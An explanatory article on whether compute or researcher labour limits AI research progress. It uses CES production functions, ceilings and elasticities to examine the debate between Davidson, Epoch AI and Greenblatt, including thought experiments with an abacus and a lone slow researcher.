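# Hard bottlenecks on AI research: what happens when compute or researchers are nearly absent

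## What are the two inputs to AI research, and why might one limit the other?

Artificial intelligence (AI) research has two main inputs. The first is the thinking of researchers, who come up with ideas, write the code to test them and interpret the results. The second is computing power, or "compute", which is time on the specialised chips that run the tests. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage holds back output however plentiful the other inputs are. AI forecasters disagree about whether compute is, or will become, a bottleneck for AI research. The question has become more pressing because AI systems have started to do research work themselves, so the supply of thinking could soon grow far faster than the supply of chips. Researchers could also be the bottleneck, since a company with unlimited chips and hardly anyone to use them might not get far.

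### One turn of the research cycle

A single project shows how research uses each input. When Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, one recalled spending at least a month on variants of "sparse attention". Attention is the part of a language model that compares each word in a text with the others, and the computation it needs grows steeply as the text gets longer. Sparse attention skips most of the comparisons. The project starts with a guess that the model will lose little accuracy if it skips the right ones.

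Guessing is fairly quick, but writing the code is slow because somebody has to rebuild that component inside a large existing program and then look for mistakes. The worst mistakes produce wrong numbers without an error message. All eight researchers Owen spoke to in 2024 described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, though AI coding tools have since changed how researchers divide their time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Import AI, the newsletter of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes engineers handing ever bigger pieces of their work to AI.

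The next step is the experimental run, in which chips train the altered model alongside an unaltered one and run the same tests on both. This can take anything from minutes to weeks. People still have work to do during a run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from an institute that tracks trends in AI, lists more than sixty research tasks, and its "Run" category includes watching for problems and keeping the chips working. But once a run has begun, extra thinking can do little to speed it up, other than ending it early.

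A researcher then has to interpret the result. If the altered model scores worse, the idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug. If it scores better, the researcher still needs to know whether the gain will hold in a much larger model, which is often expensive to find out. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many innovations that look good in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. An idea can also fail in small models and work in large ones. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), a set of interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may do nothing for a model as small as GPT-2, so a researcher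 who tried it only on small models could have discarded it. Whatever the result, it suggests a next idea, and the cycle starts again.

Coming up with the idea, writing the code and interpreting the result therefore depend mostly on researchers, while running the experiment depends mostly on compute. *Cognitive labour* means all the thinking that goes into research, including its quantity, speed and quality. A company can get more of it by hiring a second researcher, or by finding one who thinks twice as fast or is better at judging which experiments are worth running. AI systems can also supply it, though they need chips to do so. *Research compute* is the computing power used for experiments.

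### Which compute, and which progress

The same chips can also serve customers, such as people asking a chatbot questions, or carry out a final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes training compute, which the familiar "scaling laws" relate to a model's capability, from the compute used for experiments, which might be hard to replace with more researchers.

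Experiments use a large share of AI companies' research and development compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024, with only 9.6% going to final training runs. The shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclose the spending in their stock-market filings. Companies also need compute to serve their models to users. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between development and serving in 2025, after devoting a larger share to development in 2024.

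Company accounts can understate how much compute goes to experiments. Epoch AI relays press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on "training" compute in 2024 and $1 billion on research compute. But if the final training runs cost around half a billion dollars, most of the "training" money went on something else. Not all of it went on experiments in the strict sense, since development also includes generating artificial training data and training models that are never released. Spending is also only a rough measure of compute use, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

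AI progress can come from more training compute or from better software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working code and translate between languages, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. That gain came from more training compute. *Software progress* is the gain from better algorithms and data, and researchers measure it by how much training compute a given level of capability requires. If next year's developers can match this year's model with a tenth of the compute, software has progressed tenfold. Epoch AI's best guess for the current pace is about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, so the exact figure is very uncertain.

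The two kinds of gain are also hard to separate. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. At a very small scale, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance. With thirty times as much compute, it needed 26 times less. If many improvements behave like this, part of what looks like software progress comes from training ever larger models, and that progress would be harder to sustain on a fixed stock of chips. The experiments were tiny compared with current models, so any estimate of the effect in the largest ones is an extrapolation.

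### Complements, substitutes and marginal value

Economists use a *production function* to describe how much output each combination of inputs produces. In a bakery, for example, the inputs are bakers and ovens, and the output is loaves per day. Bakers and ovens are *complements*, meaning that neither can easily replace the other. If a bakery keeps hiring without adding ovens, some bakers will soon have nothing to do. Bakers and kneading machines are closer to *substitutes*, because a bakery with more machines can manage with fewer bakers. Most pairs of inputs fall between these two cases, and the dispute about AI research is largely about where compute and cognitive labour fall.

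If ten bakers with ten ovens make 1,000 loaves a day, and an eleventh baker raises this to 1,050, the *absolute marginal value* of a baker is 50 loaves. The *proportional marginal value*, which economists call the elasticity, is the percentage change in output from a 1% change in one input while the others stay the same (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). In the bakery, 10% more bakers made 5% more bread, so the elasticity is about 0.5.

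When an input is scarce, the absolute and proportional value of adding a worker can differ greatly. Suppose the bakery replaces its ten ovens with a camping stove, so that the ten bakers make 10 loaves a day between them. An eleventh baker might still raise output by 5%, or half a loaf, by finding a cleverer way to use the stove. Half a loaf isn't worth a baker's wage, but the proportional value of bakers is the same as before. If it stays the same, repeatedly doubling the staff will keep raising output.

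Or perhaps the stove is already full around the clock and nobody can think of a better way to use it. Then the eleventh baker adds nothing by either measure, and the stove is a *hard bottleneck*, meaning it sets a maximum output that no number of bakers can exceed. Neither bakery is hiring, so they look the same from outside, and the difference would show only if someone sent in a thousand bakers.

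### The intuitive case for a compute bottleneck

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) sets out the worry about compute in order to argue against it. His imaginary sceptic argues that machine learning is an empirical field. Nobody can work out from first principles which ideas will succeed, so researchers have to run experiments, and experiments take compute. The sceptic grants that better planning can stretch the compute some way, but says that past that point it doesn't matter how many brilliant AI systems are writing experiments, because the experiments all need the same limited supply of chips.

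The advocate of fast progress concedes that researchers will one day get all they can out of each experiment, and that research will then stop getting faster. But the advocate argues that it could stay very fast. If a field sped up tenfold before levelling off, it would still be moving at ten times its old pace.

The sceptic answers that ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and each later one takes more experiments than the last. Once every experiment is as efficient as it can be, a fixed number of chips can't run any more of them, so progress slows again.

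This answer brings in a separate claim, that ideas get harder to find. If compute and thinking are complements, that limits how fast research can go at any given moment. The growing difficulty of finding ideas slows research over time, and would do so even if thinking could replace compute perfectly. Economists have broad evidence for the second effect. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has taken ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. There is much less evidence on how tightly compute limits AI research.

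Forethought interviewed five researchers in March 2024. They imagined a company in which 30 AI copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person, a 900-fold rise in cognitive labour. Most of them named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint, and one said that a backlog was already waiting for chips. They still expected progress to be 2 to 20 times faster, because the copies could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, and avoid running an experiment only to realise that they had asked the wrong question.

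These researchers expected 900 times the thinking to produce at most 20 times the progress, so they took the shortage of compute seriously. Their estimates don't show whether they thought progress would reach a limit or keep increasing with more thinking. The estimates were also guesses, the interviewers had found the researchers through their own professional networks, and the scenario assumed that the company's compute would keep growing at its usual rate.

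### Why forecasters care

If AI systems can do all of the work of AI research, better software gives better AI researchers, who write better software. A *software intelligence explosion* happens if this loop makes progress accelerate without added hardware. Eth and Davidson give two reasons to worry about this. First, dangerous capabilities could arrive very suddenly, because nobody would have to wait for new chips. Second, most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests for any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Such rules would do little if software improvements made the same amount of compute many times more effective every few months.

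In such a loop, cognitive labour multiplies while the supply of chips stays fixed, so much depends on how useful the extra labour is without more research compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. The limited data count against an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it is unclear whether they do. Researchers at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, list a shortage of experiments among several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

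The loop currently looks too weak to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that, for it to do so, a one-point rise in AI capability on an Epoch AI index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual figure since coding agents appeared is 9%. They add that this figure has been rising, and that both the data and the model behind their calculations are very uncertain.

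The forecasts differ less than the arguments. Davidson put the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain within a year, on unchanged hardware, at 10 to 40%. Epoch AI's article predicts strong compute bottlenecks and leans against an explosion, but still puts the chance of software progress of that size in a year at about 15%.

AI companies today have plenty of both compute and researchers, which makes it hard to see what either could do without the other. People in a 2025 debate therefore considered two extreme cases. In the first, the companies keep all their researchers, but their only computer is a man with an abacus. In the second, they keep all their chips but have only one slow researcher.

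## When does a scarce input put a ceiling on progress?

A company with no computers couldn't train or test a language model, so its software progress would be zero. That doesn't show that a fixed stock of chips limits how fast a company can progress. In *AI in Research & Development*, a 2026 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, the economist Benjamin Jones illustrated bottlenecks with a thousand-part rocket that can't fly because its engine is missing. The example doesn't show how far a rocket with a mediocre engine could get if the other parts kept improving.

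The word "bottleneck" conflates three questions. The first is whether output is zero when an input is zero. If so, the input is *essential*. The second is whether output has a maximum when one input stays fixed and the other grows without limit. That maximum is the *ceiling*, and only an input that sets one is a hard bottleneck. The third is whether more of the plentiful input eventually becomes worthless, which can depend on whether its value is measured in absolute or proportional terms.

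Three kinds of average illustrate the difference between an input that is essential, meaning that output is zero without it, and one that puts a ceiling on progress. If two inputs both start at 1 and one grows without limit, their ordinary average and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) also grow without limit. Their harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals) never exceeds 2. If one input is zero and the other stays at 1, the ordinary average is a half, while the other two means are zero. So if research works like a geometric mean, an input can be essential without setting a ceiling.

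### The CES function

Economists usually handle these questions with the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". With K for research compute, L for cognitive labour and Y for the pace of software progress, it is:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The constant ρ, which can't exceed 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. The formula is an ordinary weighted average at ρ = 1, approaches a geometric mean as ρ approaches 0, and is a harmonic mean at ρ = −1.

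Many economists write the same constant as σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) does so in its study of AI companies. σ is useful because it describes how buyers respond to prices, which can be observed. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research for the least money will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ%.

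Suppose first that ρ is below 0. A number raised to a negative power shrinks as the number grows, so as labour becomes enormous, the labour term in the bracket approaches zero and the pace of progress approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) times K. Compute is also essential. As K falls towards zero, K^ρ becomes enormous, and raising the bracket to the negative power 1/ρ brings the pace down to zero.

At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α × L^(1−α). With no compute the pace is still zero, but with any fixed amount of compute above zero, more labour always raises the pace, without a ceiling. The labour needed grows faster than the pace, though. If α is 0.5, a company needs four times the labour to double its pace, and a million times the labour to go a thousand times faster.

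When ρ is above 0, neither input is essential. With no compute, labour alone still produces (1 − α)^(1/ρ) times L, so output grows in proportion to labour.

The formula also gives labour's proportional marginal value, which is (1 − α)L^ρ divided by the whole bracket. As labour grows, this share shrinks if ρ is below 0 and stays at 1 − α if ρ is 0.

| | ρ below 0 | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | ρ above 0 |
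|---|---|---|---|
| Pace with no compute | zero | zero | above zero |
| Ceiling with fixed compute and unlimited labour | yes | no | no |
| Absolute marginal value of labour as labour grows | falls towards zero | falls towards zero | stays above zero |
| Proportional marginal value of labour as labour grows | falls towards zero | stays at 1 − α | rises towards 1 (at ρ = 1 as well) |

The two rows on marginal value are the same if labour stays fixed and compute shrinks, because both values depend only on the ratio of the inputs.

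In the middle column, enough extra labour could restore any pace of progress, so the scarce input is not a hard bottleneck, though it is easily mistaken for one. This case matches the camping-stove bakery, where an eleventh baker added only half a loaf but still raised output by 5%.

At the other extreme, as ρ falls towards minus infinity (σ = 0), the inputs become *perfect complements*, and output depends only on the scarcer one. If every researcher needs exactly one chip and every chip exactly one researcher, a company with 100 chips gets nothing from its 101st researcher. "Complements" covers everything from this case up to, but not including, Cobb–Douglas. Saying only that compute and thinking are complements therefore implies that progress has a ceiling, but that ceiling could be 1% or a millionfold above today's pace.

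### How high is the ceiling?

If today's compute and today's labour each count as one unit, the bracket equals 1, and so does today's pace. With unlimited labour, the pace becomes α^(1/ρ), so this is the ceiling as a multiple of today's pace. Davidson's note for Forethought sets α at 0.5, so if ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times today's pace. The table also shows the pace for limited increases in labour.

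| ρ | σ | Pace with 2 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 1.40 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | none |

When ρ is near zero, a small change in it moves the ceiling a lot, from 32 at ρ = −0.2 to over a thousand at ρ = −0.1. Getting close to a high ceiling can also take a huge increase in labour. At ρ = −0.2, a company with a thousand times the labour gets only a third of the way to the ceiling, and one with a hundred thousand times the labour reaches about 20 out of 32.

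The interviewed researchers guessed that 900 times the cognitive labour would produce 2 to 20 times the progress, a range that fits very different ceilings. If α is 0.5 and we ignore the compute growth they assumed, the lower guess fits ρ = −1 and a ceiling of 2 times the progress, while the upper guess fits ρ of about −0.07 and a ceiling of about 20,000 times.

The ceiling also depends on the weight α, which gets much less attention than ρ. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 if α is a half, nearly 16 if it's a third and under 3 if it's two thirds. In these units, 1% more compute would speed up research today by about α%. So anyone who proposes a ceiling is making a claim about the value of extra compute today, as well as a claim about substitution.

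In these figures, the pace of progress is proportional to the research effort that the formula produces. Whitfill and Wu instead raise the effort to a power of at most 1, to allow for researchers who work at the same time and get in each other's way. If that power were a half, a ceiling of 32 on research effort would become a ceiling of 5.7 on the pace of progress.

Whitfill and Wu also examine how a ceiling combines with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper bound, so software progress can accelerate without limit only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier. But if that were true, human researchers could set off unlimited acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. They therefore think a ceiling nearly rules out unlimited acceleration. Progress could still speed up until it reached the ceiling,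 and that speedup would be large if the ceiling were 100 times today's pace.

### How a ceiling could arise

So far the ceiling is just a property of a formula. A research cycle that alternates between thinking and running experiments is a simple mechanism that produces one.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, five of thinking and five of waiting for the chips. If the researchers think ten times as fast, the cycle takes five and a half days and progress is 1.8 times as fast. If they think infinitely fast, the cycle still takes five days, so progress can at most double. If L is the researchers' speed and K is the chips' speed, both relative to where they started, the cycle takes 0.5/L + 0.5/K times as long as it did originally, and the pace of progress is one divided by that. This is the CES function with ρ = −1 and α = 0.5.

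Computer scientists call this arithmetic Amdahl's law, which gives the maximum speedup of a program when only part of it is made faster. Here, α is the share of the cycle spent running work on the chips. If that share were a tenth, infinitely fast thinking would make progress ten times as fast.

The arithmetic applies wherever two costs add up. Cunningham and colleagues use it for a piece of AI software with two necessary parts, only one of which AI systems can improve. As that part becomes very cheap to run, the other accounts for nearly all of the remaining cost, so further proportional improvements to the first part barely reduce the total. They call this pattern a "growth spurt" because progress speeds up for a while and then stalls.

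The ten-day cycle of strict turn-taking simplifies how a company works, since researchers usually prepare one experiment while another is running. This overlap makes the limit tighter. If a team always has the next experiment ready when the chips become free, it already completes a run every five days, and thinking faster would not increase that rate. The inputs are then perfect complements, and the ceiling on progress is today's pace.

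The ceiling holds only as long as thinking can't shorten the five days of running. If a researcher finds a way to learn the same thing from a run half as long, the ceiling doubles. In the formula, that kind of thinking works like extra compute. So the argument over compute bottlenecks is partly about whether much more cognitive labour would only shorten the thinking half of the cycle or would also let researchers learn more from each hour of compute.

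### A number borrowed from factories

Forecasting how much a bottleneck would slow AI research requires a value of ρ for that research. Epoch AI's 2025 post *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* acknowledges that no good estimate exists. Epoch's researchers had earlier concluded that a software intelligence explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort was the only input. They now argued that experiments were probably a second, complementary input, and looked for guidance in other parts of the economy, where complements are common. Their example was US manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital (equipment and buildings) is 0.7. They said that a σ of 0.7 in AI research would make an explosion fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

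Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch got from an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to a total efficiency gain of less than tenfold, so he reconstructed the argument. He rounded ρ from −0.43 to −0.4, which raises the ceiling on the pace of progress from 5 to about 6 times today's. Progress could therefore never become very fast, and it would slow down again as ideas got harder to find. This may well be what Epoch had in mind, but the ceiling limits the speed of progress, whereas Epoch's claim was about the total gain in efficiency.

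The 0.7 comes from the 2014 working-paper version of Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (2021), which uses census records to compare American factories in high-wage and low-wage places. Factories use more capital per worker where labour costs more, and the size of that difference gives σ. Local wages might also be high because the factories there use unusual technology, so Oberfield and Raval isolated wage differences that have other causes, such as a pleasant climate. They found a σ of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 within a single factory. For manufacturing as a whole it was 0.5 to 0.7, because higher wages also shift customers towards goods from factories that need fewer workers. With α at 0.5, the formula gives ceilings between 2 and 5 for the manufacturing-wide range.

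Oberfield and Raval's σ describes how the mix of capital and labour responds to a modest change in prices, starting from where the factories are now. They make no claim about a ceiling, and they say that they neither assume nor derive a formula for the sector's output. A ceiling follows only if someone else assumes that σ stays the same while labour grows without limit.

Davidson's objection about extrapolation applies to this step. Studies of this kind typically cover about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The table of ceilings shows why a twofold range is too narrow. Doubling labour gives a pace of 1.38 with ρ = −0.4 and 1.41 with Cobb–Douglas, yet the first has a ceiling of 5.7 and the second has none. Price data can distinguish the two better than output data can, but only near today's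 mix of inputs. However, if factory data can't rule out a high ceiling for AI research, they can't rule out a very low one either.

He also objects that such estimates count workers but ignore how clever or fast they are. More workers of the same kind might soon run out of machines to use, while cleverer workers might use the same machines better. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one rather than its median one. Their median answer was six times. That is slightly more than infinite labour could achieve at ρ = −0.4, so either the researchers were too optimistic or the factory estimate is wrong for AI research, and eight guesses are too few to tell which.

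But greater intelligence doesn't necessarily get progress past the ceiling. If a researcher who is twice as good simply counts as two researchers, higher quality only increases L, and the formula's ceiling holds even when L is infinite. To get past it, better thinking has to do something that more thinking of the same quality can't, such as getting twice as much information from each experiment. Davidson expects that it would, so he raises his estimate of ρ. A sceptic could accept everything he says about talent and still hold that its benefits eventually reach a limit.

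Most estimates of σ describe what happens within a year or so, and Forethought points out that longer-run studies tend to find higher values. One explanation, which Davidson takes from Chad Jones (not Benjamin Jones), is that companies need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Oberfield and Raval's results fit this explanation. When they allow the available technology to change in response to prices, their estimate of σ moves towards 1, the Cobb–Douglas value. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks, in which case the long-run value would apply almost from the start.

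Economists don't agree about the starting point, either. Davidson reports, secondhand, that published estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. But Oberfield and Raval's survey of the literature includes estimates of σ of 1.25 and of 1.3 to 1.6, all above 1, which would make the inputs substitutes and mean there is no ceiling. Those estimates come from changes over time or differences between countries, and Oberfield and Raval have doubts about that kind of evidence. Still, a forecaster can find published estimates that imply a ceiling and others that imply none.

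Davidson estimates that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He mainly infers this from the ceiling. After talking with AI researchers about what unlimited thinking could do, from improving experiments to optimising every part of the software, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Arguing from the ceiling makes the disagreement easier to see, but the ceiling has not been measured either. Davidson admits that a sceptic could defend a low ceiling. He also thinks the exact value of ρ within his range matters little until labour has grown by several factors of ten. That is true for tenfold growth, where ρ = −0.2 gives a pace of 2.8 and ρ = 0 gives 3.2, but for thousandfold growth the paces are already 10 and 32.

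Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from AI companies' records instead of borrowing a value, but their two ways of setting up the problem gave opposite answers.

### What is more intelligence worth in research?

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same mathematics to research in general. He takes up a question from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about the "marginal returns to intelligence". Jones divides research into many tasks, some for people and some for machines, and combines them with a CES function. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make the fastest progress.

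In this model, making machines 1% more productive speeds up research by 1% multiplied by the share of the budget spent on machines. Labour accounts for around two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, which leaves about one third for everything else, so the speedup is about a third of 1%. When ρ is below 0, the share spent on machines falls as they improve, because the laboratory needs to spend less on them.

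Jones then assumes the machines are infinitely productive. At ρ = −1, research becomes 2.25 times as fast, the product of two gains of 1.5 times each. The first gain comes because the machine tasks no longer slow research down. The second comes because they no longer cost anything, so the laboratory can spend the freed third of its budget on people, who then do 1.5 times as much work. If AI can take on only half of the machine tasks, because the rest need microscopes or particle accelerators, infinite intelligence speeds up research by just 44%.

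The second of those gains depends on buying more of the scarce input. In a software intelligence explosion, that input would be chips, and by definition there are no extra ones. Suppose that compute accounts for half of a company's research spending and that thinking becomes free and unlimited. At ρ = −1, progress could quadruple if the company could spend all the money it saved on more chips, but could only double with the chips it already has. Jones's ceilings are therefore too high for a company with fixed hardware.

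In his model, the better way past a bottleneck is to automate the tasks that cause it. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, research would be four times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, they would have to take over roughly half, however capable they were. If they took over 90%, it would be 225 times as fast. The same reasoning applied to AI companies suggests that the limit would come from work that can't be replaced by thinking, and running experiments is the obvious candidate.

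Most of these results depend on ρ being about −1. Jones takes that value from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found ρ below 0 in all of them, with a median near −1. This evidence comes from research rather than factories, but it is based on differences between people who work together, so Jones has to assume that machines and people combine in the same way. The extrapolation problem also applies here, since no human team has a member a million times as productive as the others.

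In his 2026 talk, Jones used history to argue that "bottlenecks kill infinities," meaning that even a huge improvement in one input has a limited effect when other inputs are scarce. He said that computer calculations per dollar had risen about 10^17-fold over five decades, while the productivity of the whole economy had only tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't obviously sped up as a result.

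The history of computers is evidence that huge gains in one input can have modest effects, but not that there is a ceiling. A Cobb–Douglas economy in which computing had an exponent of just 0.028 would also triple its output after a 10^17-fold improvement in computing, and would triple it again after the next such improvement. Distinguishing a low ceiling from a small exponent would require checking whether the gains from computing are approaching zero or are just small.

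Jones expects the answer to differ between fields. Superintelligent machines could multiply progress enormously where nearly every task is cognitive, and he suggests pure mathematics and software design as examples. He expects much smaller gains in drug development or particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work. AI research fits both descriptions because it is a kind of software design that depends heavily on experiments.

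## What happens with only an abacus, or with only one researcher?

Both thought experiments come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He proposed them in a long comment on Davidson's Forethought note about compute bottlenecks, which Davidson posted on the online forum LessWrong in April 2025. Greenblatt thought that Davidson and Epoch AI were misusing the CES function. He argued that anyone who calculates a ceiling from ρ alone is assuming that research isn't already badly short of compute or labour. His thought experiments describe two worlds in which that assumption is false.

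In one scenario, AI companies have all of today's compute, but only one person, Bob, works on AI. He is as capable as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. An economist in Bob's world could use a ρ of about −0.4 to conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers, each running billions of times faster than Bob, would make progress only about four times as fast as he does. The real world has far more thinking than Bob can supply and no superintelligent researchers, yet its progress is obviously much more than four times as fast as his would be.

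In the other world, the companies have all of today's researchers, but their only computer is a man with an abacus, who manages about one operation every ten seconds. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. The economist could use the same ρ to announce that such chips would speed up AI research only fourfold, which is just as absurd. (The fourfold figure really belongs to a ρ of −0.5, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.)

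In both worlds, the economist multiplies the pace he sees by the same small number. That method can't be right from every starting point, so Greenblatt asked why anyone should trust it from ours. He thought it would be an "astonishing coincidence" if compute and labour were in balance today, given how much faster compute has grown.

Davidson replied that he had assumed a rough balance because both inputs still seem to be worth a lot. AI companies pay a great deal for top researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute. But he didn't think the two worlds counted against the CES function. With only an abacus, an extra researcher would be worth about nothing, because he would have no compute to use. Everyone would see that compute was the hard bottleneck, so nobody could claim that more of it wouldn't help. In Bob's world, companies would pay about nothing for more compute, since Bob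 can't use what he already has. The economist's argument works only in a world where neither input is a hard bottleneck, and in his world one of them is.

### The ceiling depends on the starting point

Putting both worlds into one CES function shows who is right about this. The ceiling of α^(1/ρ) applies only where compute and labour each count as one unit, as they do today. From any other starting point, the elasticity of progress to compute takes the place of the weight α:

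Ceiling from unlimited labour, as a multiple of the present pace = (elasticity of progress to compute)^(1/ρ)

When ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 5.7 times the present pace with Davidson's elasticity of 0.5, 316 times with an elasticity of 0.1, and 1.3 times with one of 0.9. The elasticity varies with how much of each input a company has, so the economist in Bob's world was wrong to use 0.5 there.

To see how wrong he was, take a company with 1,000 equally good researchers and give the two inputs equal elasticities today. Bob then supplies a ten-thousandth of today's cognitive labour. For the abacus world, set compute at 10^−16 of today's level, which is the ratio of one abacus to one chip. That is generous to the abacus, because a real company would be losing far more than one chip. With ρ = −0.4 throughout, the formula gives these results:

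| | Today | Bob's world | Abacus world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace compared with today's | 1 | about 1/1,900 | about 6 × 10^−16 |
| Gain from doubling compute | 38% | 1.5% | almost 100% |
| Gain from doubling labour | 38% | 96% | 0.00002% |
| Ceiling from unlimited compute, as a multiple of that world's own pace | 5.7 | 1.06 | 10^16 |
| Ceiling from unlimited labour, as a multiple of that world's own pace | 5.7 | 10,600 | 1.000001 |

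Bob would need about 1,900 years to make a year's worth of today's progress. If an economist in Bob's world measured the effect of 1% more compute, he would find a gain of about 0.025% and calculate that unlimited labour could raise research to at most about 10,600 times Bob's pace, or 5.7 times ours. An economist in the abacus world would find that more compute could speed up research ten million billion times. These figures aren't credible as forecasts, because they stretch the formula over sixteen orders of magnitude. But they show that Davidson is right that the CES function, used consistently, doesn't produce the absurd conclusions Greenblatt described.

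Greenblatt is right that ρ alone doesn't determine the ceiling. Davidson's elasticity of 0.5 is a guess, and he told Greenblatt he thought it was roughly right but not exact.

Greenblatt made another objection, which he considered more damaging. The CES function treats the two inputs alike, so if it caps progress from unlimited labour with today's compute, it also caps progress from unlimited compute with today's labour. He used the abacus to ridicule this, but in the abacus world the ceiling on what more compute could do is enormous. The table's column for today supports his objection better. With a ρ of −0.4 and equal elasticities, today's researchers would progress less than six times as fast as they do now, even if they had unlimited chips. Sceptics about a software intelligence explosion rarely defend this implication of their model.

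### In what sense is the other input worthless?

Davidson said that the plentiful input would be worth "~0" in both worlds. Whether that is true depends on ρ and on whether value is measured in absolute or proportional terms.

With only an abacus and ρ at −0.4, the pace of research is close to zero, and extra researchers barely change it. Doubling the staff adds 0.00002%, and even an unlimited staff would add only 0.0001%. Compute is a hard bottleneck here, as Davidson said.

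Bob's world is less extreme, because extra compute still helps a little. Doubling it adds 1.5% to his pace, and unlimited compute would add 6%. In absolute terms, though, that 1.5% is about 1/48,000 of the progress the same doubling would bring today, so a company would not pay for a whole second set of data centres to get it.

Under Cobb–Douglas, doubling the researchers in the abacus world makes progress 41% faster, as it would today. But the company is moving at a hundred-millionth of today's pace, so the absolute gain is tiny. Bob, the lone researcher, moves at a hundredth of today's pace, and doubling his compute also makes him 41% faster.

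| Gain from doubling the plentiful input | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 (Cobb–Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's world (compute is plentiful) | 1.5% | 9% | 41% |
| Abacus world (labour is plentiful) | 0.00002% | 0.04% | 41% |

This is a problem for Davidson's argument, which infers a hard bottleneck from the claim that nobody in these worlds would pay for more of the plentiful input. Companies pay for absolute gains, and in the abacus world those are negligible under Cobb–Douglas too. No employer would pay a salary for a share of a hundred-millionth of today's progress. Companies would therefore be unwilling to pay whether or not there was a ceiling, so we can't use the abacus world to determine which kind of function describes AI research.

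The two cases differ in whether a vast amount of the plentiful input could make up for the missing one. Under Cobb–Douglas, Bob could match today's whole staff of 1,000 if he had 10,000 times today's compute. With ρ at −0.4, unlimited compute would raise his pace by less than 7%. With ρ at −0.2, the lower end of the range that Davidson thinks most likely, it would roughly double his pace. He would still be about 300 times slower than we are, so labour would remain a hard bottleneck, though extra compute would help.

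The formula misses that researchers can do arithmetic themselves. Davidson's Forethought note credits Greenblatt with the idea that an infinite number of AI researchers could replace compute completely by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson calls this infeasible in practice, but says it means that a ρ below 0 can't be right in the absolute limit. The idea is plausible when the only computer is an abacus, because an employee with a pencil can do sums about as fast as the man with the abacus. A staff of 1,000 could therefore raise the company's compute roughly a thousandfold by giving up research and calculating instead. Doubling the staff would then double both the compute and the pace of research.

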